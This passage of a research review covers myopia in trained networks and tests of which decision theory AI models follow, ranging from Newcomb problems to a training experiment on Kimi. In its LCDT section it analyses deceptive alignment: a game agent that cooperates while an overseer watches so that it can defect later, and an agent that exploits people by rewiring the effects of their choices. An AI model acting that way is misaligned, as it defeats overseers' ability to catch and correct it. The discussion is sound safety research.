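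They contrast two explanations for the fact that activations at one token help with later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things that are useless for the present prediction because later predictions will need them. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what the present prediction needs, and this happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, they trained transformers in a way that cannot reward pre-caching. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position *j*, and let θᵢ be the model's parameters as used at position *i*. The parameters are the same everywhere, and the subscript only marks where the model uses them. The two kinds of training follow these gradients:

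ordinary: the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all *i* ≤ *j*

myopic: the sum of ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ over all *i*

A myopically trained model can still read its earlier activations, but during training the loss at one position doesn't change how the model learns to process earlier positions. The *myopia gap* is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A gap near zero favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that the features a model computes to predict the next token are also the ones most useful for predicting later tokens.

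Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing ahead should help. At each position the model receives a random number *x*. Usually it only has to return *x*, but with probability *p* it has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but computing one at each position and adding them up later is easy. With *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03. Always answering zero would give 1.26. A probe could read sin(10*x*) from the ordinary model's first layer at the position where *x* arrived. The gap was still large at *p* = 0.01, where the chance that a given sine is never needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

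Natural text gave a much smaller gap. The researchers trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The difference of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gives the correct token about 1.13 times as much probability as the myopic model does, on geometric average. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to use, but worse further in. In another experiment, the researchers gave a new model the ordinary model's activations for all earlier tokens and trained it only on its prediction at the current position. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy at the current position by helping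 with later tokens.

Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they also found that the gap grows with size from 70 million upward. This fits the rhyme studies, in which larger models planned more. But the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before the researchers trained them further, with or without the restriction. A large model may have had more pre-caching to unlearn, so part of the growing gap could come from switching methods.

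### A third source of unused features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in very small models. On simple children's stories, myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones 2.53. This study used different texts from Wu and colleagues and a different restriction on training. In a transformer, one set of weights determines what each token passes on to later ones. Wu and colleagues let errors at later tokens train these weights, and blocked those errors only from reaching the activations that feed into them. Rofin and colleagues also blocked later errors from training the weights. Some of their gap may therefore arise because the weights were never trained to pass information on properly. Probes read grammatical features about equally well in both kinds of model, so the myopic models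 did not lack simple syntax.

Rofin and colleagues also describe another possibility besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns for use at position 30 will also appear at position 3, where it may serve no purpose. In their experiments, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented even squares whose contents made no difference to the next legal move, though less accurately than other squares. They traced the training updates responsible and found that circuit sharing had contributed more than pre-caching, with 95% intervals of 2.9 to 9.9 and 0.6 to 3.1 respectively on their scale. Myopic training blocks pre-caching but not circuit sharing, so even a myopically trained transformer may compute things that its present output does not need.

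Retraining a large model for such an analysis is too expensive, but Rofin and colleagues found a substitute that works on a finished one. They ablate a feature at one token and calculate

Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q means that the feature mainly serves later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, features with an extremely high or low Q often related to computer code or the formal structure of a text. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. It relied less on features with a high Q than on features that serve the next prediction, which they regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. That result is an average over ordinary text, so the model may still plan in special cases such as rhymes. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it is trained to do. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models*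 (2025), models trained on artificial grammars mostly prepare for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carry information about much later steps.

### Looking ahead without valuing what comes later

None of these measurements shows what a network values. Suppose a magazine prints chess positions and pays a reader £10 each time she names the move a strong engine would choose. She has to think several moves ahead to earn the money, but each payment depends only on her answer to that position, and her answers don't affect which positions the magazine prints next. She can therefore look far ahead in the game while caring only about the next £10.

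Leela's policy network learned under the same conditions, because training scored how well it matched the search results in each position separately. Wins and losses influenced the search results, but the network received no later reward for matching those results. The future moves that Jenner and colleagues found represented inside Leela may only help it predict the search result for the current position.

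Leela might still have acquired winning as an internal goal. It would then be far-sighted, because no move before the last one brings any reward by itself. A network with the goal of winning and a network with the goal of matching the search would choose the same moves wherever the search finds the winning one. Whether Leela evaluates moves myopically depends on what serves as a reward inside it, which nobody has identified.

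The magazine could test whether its reader cares about later prizes by offering her easier positions next month if she gives a wrong answer today. If she cares only about the next £10, she will refuse, however many moves ahead she can calculate. Leela never faced such a trade in training, because its answer to one position did not affect its score for another.

Behaviour can also be non-myopic without look-ahead. The agents studied by Krueger and colleagues each had a single number for a policy and could not represent the next round, yet some gave up immediate reward in a way that increased later reward. Training had selected that behaviour, and examining the agents' internals would have revealed no plan. Whether a network looks ahead therefore does not show whether it will act myopically.

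### A rule that ignores effects on other agents

Some AI safety researchers want myopia because they hope it would rule out deception. A system has to care about the future to behave well under supervision in order to misbehave later. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online post, argues that setting γ to 0 is not enough to rule out deception, citing results from Krueger and colleagues. It proposes a different kind of myopia, in which the agent assumes that its decision can't influence any other agent, including its own future self.

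LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) starts with a causal model in which some variables are labelled as decisions, either the agent's own or someone else's. Before scoring an action by its causal effects, the agent cuts the last link in every path from its present decision to another decision. It then predicts other agents' behaviour from fixed probabilities for what it will do, so those predictions stay the same whichever action it is considering.

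In one of the post's test cases, an agent passes through some situations with an overseer and some without, and can't tell which kind it is in. If it defects in front of the overseer, it gets a reward of 1 and the game ends. If it defects without one, it gets 4. If it cooperates, it moves to the next situation. If there is one situation of each kind and the overseen one comes first, an agent that defects with probability *d* has an expected reward of *d* + 4*d*(1 − *d*). This is highest at *d* = 5/8, so an agent that plans ahead will sometimes cooperate under supervision to reach the larger reward. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the overseer, so only the unsupervised case matters to its choice, and it always defects. This is intended because developers then see the defection during training and can correct it.

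An LCDT agent can still care about later payoffs, so it is not myopic in the sense of ignoring them. In the game of Krueger and colleagues, the present move affects the next reward with no other decision in between. An LCDT agent would therefore keep that link, and if it valued the next reward at more than half its size, it would cooperate and fail the test. The post accepts that such an agent could start building a factory if it expected its future self to continue the work. When a commenter called the name misleading, one of the post's authors suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

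The rule makes an agent much less useful, since an LCDT agent has no reason to ask somebody to open a door. Its authors reply that the agent could still be valuable as a simulator. For example, it could predict the answer that a large group of idealised human advisers would give, which it can do without influencing anybody. But a detailed simulation of people may contain parts that count as agents, and the LCDT agent would then misjudge how changes to its own simulation affect the result. One of the authors agreed that this was a real concern.

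Another commenter described an agent that considers burning somebody's kite. The agent must assume that the person is as likely to fly the kite afterwards as before, which makes its picture of the world incoherent. The authors replied that the agent learns from an accurate model and makes the cuts only when it decides. One of them accepted the incoherence, arguing that an agent that burns kites will also do so in training, where people can see it. The commenter objected that an agent that ignores its effects on people will accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere. Correcting each harm as it appears could take a very long time.

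The same commenter pointed out that the agent could exploit people without changing their decisions, by changing what those decisions lead to. If it expects somebody to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B did. The authors answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, and the commenter agreed that this was true in many cases.

The proposal also depends on which parts of the agent's model are labeled as agents. If the model represents a person as a large collection of cells, none of which counts as an agent, then nothing gets cut and deception becomes possible again. The post suggests that a network might learn the concept of an agent by itself, or learn it from people, who tend to see agents even where there are none, but it gives no experiment that supports either suggestion.

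To find out whether a network follows LCDT, an inspector would need to find the network's causal model, identify which parts of it the network treats as agents, and check whether the network ignores its effects on those agents when it scores an action. A probe could not settle this, because an LCDT agent knows how people react to its actions and sets that knowledge aside only when deciding. A probe might therefore read an accurate forecast of someone's reaction from a network that follows the rule perfectly. The inspector would have to change the forecast inside the network and see whether the choice changes. A network that doesn't follow LCDT might still be myopic under some other rule, according to the post.

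### What researchers can measure so far

Researchers can check whether a system's training objective is myopic by reading the training code, as long as they also check outer loops such as population-based training. They can measure how much of a model's computation helps with later outputs by retraining small models, or estimate it with Q in models that are already trained. To test for myopic evaluation, they mostly rely on the system's behaviour in games like the one Krueger and colleagues used, but an evidential agent can look far-sighted in these games even if it is myopic.

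*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* comes closer to testing evaluation itself. It reports a direction in the activations of Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers. Pushing the activations along this direction shifts the model's choices between sooner and later rewards, including a kind of choice about money that was not used to find the direction. The model might be giving later rewards a different weight, or it might be imitating a patient or impatient person without calculating any payoffs. Telling these apart would require changing only the size the model represents for one later reward and seeing whether its choice changes accordingly.

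## What choices in Newcomb-like problems reveal about the rule behind them

Causal and evidential evaluation favour different actions in Newcomb-like problems, so one way to find out which a system uses is to record what it chooses in them. Researchers have done this with simple learning agents and with language models. We begin with the learning agents because anyone can look up how they reach their choices and compare that with what the choices seem to show.

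### Learners that end up taking both boxes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that learn in much the same way as the Q-learning agents of the previous section. These agents usually take the action with the highest estimated reward but occasionally try another, and they have no causal model and no representation of a predictor. Their environment is unusual because rewards depend on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions) as well as on the action it takes. In one of the paper's examples, other drivers learn that self-driving cars never take risks, so they cut in front of them more often. Careful driving then slows the cars more than it would in a trial with unsuspecting drivers.

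In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, it finds the opaque box full with probability *p*. Its expected rewards are

one box: 10*p*

both boxes: 10*p* + 5

average for the policy: *p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*) · (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Always taking only the opaque box is the best policy, and it earns 10. Suppose an agent with this policy tries taking both boxes a few times. It gets 15 each time, so its estimate for taking both rises above its estimate for taking one. It switches to taking both, the opaque box is then usually empty, and the agent ends up earning 5. It doesn't switch back, because taking only the opaque box now earns nothing.

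Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, a concept from philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward of all available actions, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, since at *p* = 0 both boxes earn 5 and one box earns 0. Always taking one box is not, since at *p* = 1 it earns 10 and taking both would earn 15. The proof assumes that the agent's probability of taking its top-rated action approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate, which normally requires it to keep trying every action.

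Without that continued exploration, the actions the agent keeps taking must still be as good as each other, but the ones it has abandoned could be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that stopped exploring early might take one box forever because it never learned how much taking both would pay.

In some problems, such as Death in Damascus, the learners' policies never converge. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. Whichever city the agent favours becomes the worse choice, so the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. The learners can't do that because they nearly always take their top-rated action.

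These agents take both boxes, as a causal evaluator would, but they evaluate each action by averaging the rewards that followed it, which is a way of estimating P(*r* | *a*), the probability that evidential evaluation uses. They take both boxes because this predictor forecasts their policy and not the action they draw from it. Given the policy, the action provides no further information about the opaque box. In the more usual version, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, which Bell and colleagues note is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The same learner would find that taking one box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000, so it would take one. An observer who saw only the choices might call the agent causal in the first case and evidential in the second, even though it used the same method in both.

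Other agents assign values to whole policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decisions under uncertainty in which an agent may consider several hypotheses possible without giving them probabilities, and rates each policy by its worst case among them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this type and gave it Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and expects one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is ten times that probability, plus $1 whenever the agent takes both boxes, which comes to

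(11 − 10α) + *p*(20α − 11)

This rises with *p* if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55, so the best policy is then to always take one box. In simulations the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. It didn't have to learn the payoffs or the predictor's accuracy, because the experimenters had supplied them. With those known, the worst-case part of the theory has little effect, and the agent takes one box because it scores policies. An evidential agent also takes one box, but according to Aryal and colleagues it does so for a reason that can lead to wrong choices in other problems, while their agent does so for the correct reason.

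### What the theories advise

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also takes one box. In the notation used earlier, its score is

functional score of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(procedure outputs *a*)) · U(*o*)

The intervention fixes what the agent's decision procedure returns, wherever that procedure runs. If a predictor forecast the choice by running a copy of the procedure, its forecast changes too, and so does the choice of a psychological twin. The smoking lesion doesn't change, because nobody's lesion depends on what the procedure returns. This gives the three theories different patterns of advice:

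| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Smoke | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Refrain | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | Smoke | Cooperate |

The evidential row holds only for an agent that knows little about itself, so asking about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion may not be enough for a tester to identify the rule. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving that everyone with the lesion feels and nobody else does. A person who notices the craving already knows that she has the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 99% whether or not she smokes. With the utilities used earlier (1,000 for smoking and 1,000,000 for escaping cancer), her evidential scores are 11,000 for smoking and 10,000 for refraining. For a person who notices no craving, the scores are 991,000 and 990,000, so the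 evidential evaluator smokes in both cases.

In the tickle defence of evidential theory, a "tickle" is any sensation that tells the agent what its action would otherwise have revealed. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended this defence, as Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). They argued that a sophisticated agent always has something like a tickle, because it can know its own beliefs and desires. A common cause can make a rational agent act in a certain way only through those beliefs and desires, so an agent that already knows them learns nothing more from its action. In Newcomb's problem, such an evidential agent would take both boxes.

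Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation need not reach that point. In his model, an undecided agent's inclination drifts towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential score. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, that choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the opaque box. Let *g* be the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Taking one box scores higher when *g* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means *g* is above 0.001. An agent that begins undecided, with a large *g*, drifts towards one box until it is nearly certain and *g* has shrunk to 0.001, where the scores are equal and deliberation stops. But an agent that begins almost certain of taking both boxes already has a very small *g*, and ends up taking both.

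Huttegger drops one of the assumptions that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and finds plausible models of deliberation in which evidential agents come to agree with causal ones. But on his account, the two theories still conflict when an agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly. This makes testing difficult, because an evidential evaluator might choose either option in Newcomb's problem, and either option in the smoking lesion, depending on what it knows about itself and how it deliberates.

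### What language models answer

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do in a Newcomb-like problem. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, and colleagues introduced a set of multiple-choice questions for this purpose in 2024. They found that models that reasoned better about such problems and did better on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, the current question set, DTBench, has 537 questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. Anthropic says they concern situations that involve faithful predictions of a model's own behaviour or dealings with near copies of it, and that a second specialist validated all of them.

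The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Epoch AI leaves them out of the accuracy score because they have no correct answers, so a model could get full marks while favouring either evidential or causal theory. Researchers can classify each attitude answer as agreeing with evidential theory only, causal theory only, both or neither. Functional theory has no category of its own, so if a model follows it and takes one box, its answer counts as evidential. One of the benchmark's makers explained that they left functional theory out to limit the benchmark's scope and because the other two theories are better defined.

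More capable models still seem more likely to give evidential answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that found this link again. Better reasoning could lead models to evidential decision theory, but more capable models have also learned more from what people have written about these problems, and their developers train them in different ways.

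A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), found a strong leaning towards evidential theory with a different set of questions. It used a program to produce 64 problems that varied in type, subject matter and payoffs. Fifteen leading models gave 5,760 responses, an average of six per model and problem. On average, 84.07% of the answers about attitudes supported evidential theory. However, the models answered 93.8% of the questions about evidential theory correctly, compared with 48.7% for causal theory. Because they often misjudged what causal theory recommends, their evidential answers are poor evidence that they considered causal theory and rejected it.

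In early 2026, an experimenter gave Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box. Six also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 had little confidence in its answer. Qwen3-Max declined because the question asked for its "personal" view. This combination of one-boxing and smoking matches the functional row of the table, and some models mentioned functional decision theory by name. But the test was informal, with very few answers per model, and the word "personal" may have influenced the answers.

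The experimenter's most useful question changed the million dollars to $1,001. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated the expected winnings with a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

one box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek switched to both boxes, but Grok stayed with one. All three theories recommend both boxes at these odds, because evidential and functional decision theory favor one box only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 99.95%. So Grok's answer doesn't follow from any of the three formulas, or from the calculation it had just written out. Grok may have treated "take one box" as a principle, or repeated its answer to the original problem. Claude also stayed with one box, but it reasoned as if the predictor were always right, in which case one box pays slightly more. Two models can thus give the same answer but differ in how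 accurate they assume the predictor is, or in whether a calculation influenced their answer.

### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a realistic problem for a language model, since companies run many copies of one model at once. Suppose that when a player cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2.

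An evidential evaluator will not necessarily cooperate with its copy, because a language model's output is partly random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability *c* of cooperating, but each draws its answer separately. The model's own choice is therefore evidence about its copy's choice only if the model's estimate of *c* is uncertain. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher evidential score only if it raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than ½ compared with defecting.

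| What the model believes about *c* | Chance that the copy cooperates if the model cooperates | Chance that the copy cooperates if the model defects | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | ⅔ | ⅓ | Defect |
| Exactly ½ | ½ | ½ | Defect |

A model that had measured its own habits over thousands of runs would be in the situation described in the last row, where defecting is the right choice under both evidential and causal evaluation. This is the tickle defence with self-knowledge in place of the craving. Someone who sees a model defect against its copy therefore can't conclude that the model evaluates causally without knowing what it believes about itself.

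Kundu and colleagues varied the evidence by telling nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Each model chose ten times at each level. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. When it was, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. A purely causal evaluator would not respond this way, because being similar to another player gives it no influence over that player.

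The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and its cooperation rose only slowly with similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven cases out of ten, but never at 100%, and none of the three theories obviously explains why.

Judging by their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that this player would otherwise defect. With the illustrative payoffs above, cooperating then scores *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1 and defecting scores 0, so a model should switch at 50%. A few models assumed instead that a player who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one. Defecting then scores 2(1 − *s*), so the model should switch at 75%. The same decision rule can therefore produce different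 switching points. The models also seem to have cooperated mostly out of self-interest, since they hardly ever mentioned concern for the players' combined welfare.

Some results don't fit the view that the models calculate with evidence. Three models cooperated in some cases when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were only random noise. A number unrelated to the other player's choices is no evidence about them, and an evidential evaluator with this information would ignore it. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. They may have learned to associate the word "similar" with cooperation, and this association could explain part of the trend in the six more orderly models as well.

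### Training Kimi to defect

In August 2026, researchers tested whether training can change a model's views on decision theory by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The versions were stories about situations such as rival market stalls and fishing boats, and the prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi still usually recognised the game. Some versions used the payoffs above, and others gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2.

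At each training step, Kimi produced 16 responses to every prompt. Each response received the average number of points that its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses that did better than the group average more likely, and those that did worse less likely. Suppose that 90% of responses cooperate. In a large group,

cooperating earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

defecting earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

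and the average is 0.9, so training favours defection. The same happens at every other level of cooperation. After 70 steps the training had converged, with the average reward lower than at the start, because a group of defectors earns 0 each and a group of cooperators earns 1. The mechanism is the one that Bell and colleagues analysed. All 16 responses come from the same policy, so within the group the choice to defect does not go along with defection by the others.

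Kimi's stated views also changed. Asked 1,000 times for the correct decision theory, it named causal theory 3.4 times as often as before training. On the 130 attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed with evidential theory alone. Only three of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract questions, so the change was not confined to the kind of game used in training. Kimi answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, almost the same as before, so training changed which theory it favoured without noticeably affecting how well it reasoned about these problems.

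How much Kimi's views appeared to change depended on the question. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 cases before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether an online forum whose members are known for favouring cooperation recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it tended to persuade itself that the forum was right. If Kimi has a settled view, the two questions should not have produced such different answers.

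One online commenter argued that the training had gone wrong, since the average reward fell. The experimenters and another commenter replied that this is normal when a model trains against copies of itself. Standard algorithms improve a policy against opponents that they treat as fixed, and the trained Kimi would beat the original. Rewarding the total score of a group would favour cooperation instead. The first commenter also pointed out that the prompts described a game in which both players can gain, while the training compared each response with its group, so one response could gain only if others lost. He suggested telling the model how the reward was actually computed. The experimenters replied that subtracting the group average only makes training less noisy, and that defection would win even without it.

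A commenter who generally prefers functional theory thought it probably also recommends defection in this setting. If so, it would be wrong to call the trained behaviour causal, although Kimi's answers did move towards causal theory. Others asked why the experiment relied on questions that separate only causal from evidential theory, when the other theories Kimi had favoured were mostly functional theory and its relatives. The experimenters stress that they designed the training to produce the effect as cheaply as possible, and that they can't say how large it would be in the training of commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, each chose functional theory in all 100 answers.

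### One pattern, several explanations

A model that takes one box and smokes could be following functional decision theory. It could also be an evidential evaluator that takes the craving into account in the smoking problem but has too little information about its own inclinations to apply the tickle defence to the boxes. Or it could be repeating answers from its training text without evaluating the options. That text contains decades of argument about these problems, and many of the people who discuss them online favour one-boxing and smoking. New questions, like most of those in DTBench, prevent a model from reciting a memorised answer, but it can still recognise the type of problem and give the usual response, just as Kimi recognised the prisoner's dilemma in a story about market stalls.

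An agent may also take one box because of how it was trained. The learner in Newcomb's problem that stopped exploring does so out of habit, and a language model could acquire a similar habit if human raters prefer that answer. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer. Such an agent is influenced by both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge its actions, and which of them describes its behaviour depends on the situation. For example, suppose the overseer uses the evidential formula and gives 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. An agent that wants points and evaluates causally will take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. Its choices would look evidential even though it had never used the evidential formula.

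A model's explanation of its choice helps somewhat in identifying the rule behind it, but training can shape the explanation along with the choice. In the Kimi experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer. In one response from the start of training, Kimi considers the argument that defecting pays more whatever the copy does, then decides that identical models will choose alike and cooperates. In a response to the same prompt from the end of training, it relies on the argument for defecting and gives little weight to the idea that identical models choose alike. Training had made the argument for defecting more common because it tends to come before defection. Kimi may still have used that argument to reach its answer, but we can't tell from the text alone, since a model can reason one way and choose another, as Grok did when it calculated that taking both boxes pays more and then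 took only one.

One commenter on the experiment doubted that such tests measure a preference. On this view, a language model can play characters who favour any of the theories, and which character answers depends on the model's prediction of what the user wants to hear. People who ask about functional decision theory are usually enthusiasts for it, so a model might endorse it because that answer would please them. Kimi's opposite answers to the two questions about cooperation fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

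Better-designed questions can rule out some of these explanations. An experimenter could raise the predictor's accuracy in small steps, vary the amounts in the boxes, and check whether the model always switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at the point given by the evidential formula. A model that did so in hundreds of unfamiliar versions would be neither reciting an answer nor evaluating causally. But the functional formula gives the same switching points in these problems. Distinguishing the two would require cases like the smoking lesion, where the evidential recommendation depends on what the model treats as known about its own inclinations. The experimenter can state in the prompt that the model has a craving, but can't tell from the choice whether the model took the craving into account, which is one reason to look for evidence inside the network.

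## Why causal and evidential evaluation coincide in chess and Sokoban

Looking inside a network can reveal its evaluation rule only if different rules would make it compute different things. In chess and Sokoban, causal and evidential evaluation give every move the same score as long as the player sees everything that influences both its choice and the outcome, because its choice then gives it no new information about those influences.

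### When an action carries no news

Let *s* be what the agent observes before it acts, and let *u* stand for any other facts that affect the outcome and that the action cannot change. The agent doesn't know *u*, so it has to average over the possibilities:

evidential: P(*o* | *a*, *s*) = Σ P(*u* | *a*, *s*) · P(*o* | *a*, *s*, *u*)

causal: P(*o* | do(*a*), *s*) = Σ P(*u* | *s*) · P(*o* | *a*, *s*, *u*)

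Both sums run over the possible values of *u*. The last factor is the same in both, because once *s* and *u* are fixed, an action has the same result whether the agent chose it or someone forced it. Only the first factor differs, because an evidential evaluator treats the action as evidence about *u* and a causal evaluator does not.

Suppose the agent picks its action using only *s* and perhaps some private randomness that affects nothing else. Anyone who knows *s* then learns nothing about *u* from the action, so P(*u* | *a*, *s*) = P(*u* | *s*). This makes the two sums equal, so P(*o* | *a*, *s*) = P(*o* | do(*a*), *s*). Both rules multiply these probabilities by the same utilities and add up the results, so each action's score is the same under both.

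*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that predict the effects of their actions, proves this equality and lists the conditions it requires. An action must have the same result whether it is chosen or imposed, and imposing it must not change how the rest of the world works. Nothing outside *s* may influence both the action and the outcome. Every action being compared must also have some chance of occurring in *s*, because otherwise P(*o* | *a*, *s*) is undefined. An agent that is completely certain of its choice therefore has no evidential score for the alternatives.

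A hidden fact doesn't by itself make causal and evidential evaluation differ. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person can't let the colour influence her choice. If she records her own attempts, she will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%, the same rates she would get if somebody else dictated her presses.

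Suppose she instead watches a person who sees the colour and presses the right button nine times in ten. When he presses A, the light is red 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, of the time. When he presses B, it is green 86% of the time. She would be wrong to expect the same success from her own presses because, unlike his, they can't depend on the colour. If he called out the colour each time, she could include it in *s* and the two probabilities would agree again.

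In a causal diagram, the route from his press back to the light and on to the door is a back-door path. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) uses this term to restate the general rule that seeing an action and setting it are equivalent if the observations leave no back-door path open between the action and the outcome.

### A push and a move

In Sokoban, if the agent is directly to the left of a box and the square to the box's right is empty, moving right pushes the box right. This happens with probability 1 whether the network chose the move or an experimenter forced it, so causal and evidential evaluation give the same next board.

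Whether the network solves the whole level also depends on its later moves. The plan in its memory influences both those moves and the present one, but the board doesn't show that plan. If an onlooker sees the network push a box past the nearest target, he may infer that it has found a longer plan that works, and become more confident that it will solve the level. A push forced by an experimenter would give him no reason to infer this. The two probabilities therefore differ for an onlooker who sees only the current board, but they agree once *s* includes the earlier boards, from which the network computed its memory. An evaluator can also avoid this difference by scoring the push together with a plan that fixes the later moves.

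In chess, *u* includes the opponent's strength. Suppose that a trap works against 80% of weak opponents and 20% of strong ones, that the two kinds are equally common, and that the position gives no hint about which kind the player faces. Both formulas then give the trap a 50% chance of working, because setting it is no evidence about the opponent. It could be evidence to an onlooker who knew less than the player, for example if somebody had told only the player that the opponent was weak.

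*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes chess programs as a case in which the environment has information about the agent only through its actions, though self-play seems to be a counterexample.

### An opponent with the same weights

Leela trained on games that an engine played against itself, so the opponent was a copy of the player. A player might therefore treat its own move as evidence about its copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions, allows for this kind of inference between AI systems built from the same base model.

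But a chess opponent replies after seeing the board. If White puts a knight on g6, Black has to deal with it, and would have to even if someone else had chosen the move for White. The move influences the reply by changing the position, which is an ordinary causal effect that both causal and evidential evaluators take into account.

That answers most of the objection, though the shared weights still influence both the move and the reply without appearing on the board. Imagine that there are two versions of a network, one bold and one cautious, and that a player doesn't know which it is. The bold version offers a certain sacrifice 90% of the time and the cautious one 10%. Faced with the same sacrifice, a bold opponent accepts it 80% of the time and a cautious one 20%. If both versions are equally likely beforehand, the chances that the copy accepts are

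evidential: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

causal: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

A player that knows it is the bold version uses 0.8 under both rules. The two rules therefore give the same value only if the player can learn nothing new about itself from its move. Sjölander describes the limiting case, in which every relevant fact about an agent is fixed. The correct expectations are then the same whether the agent chooses an act or the act is imposed from outside.

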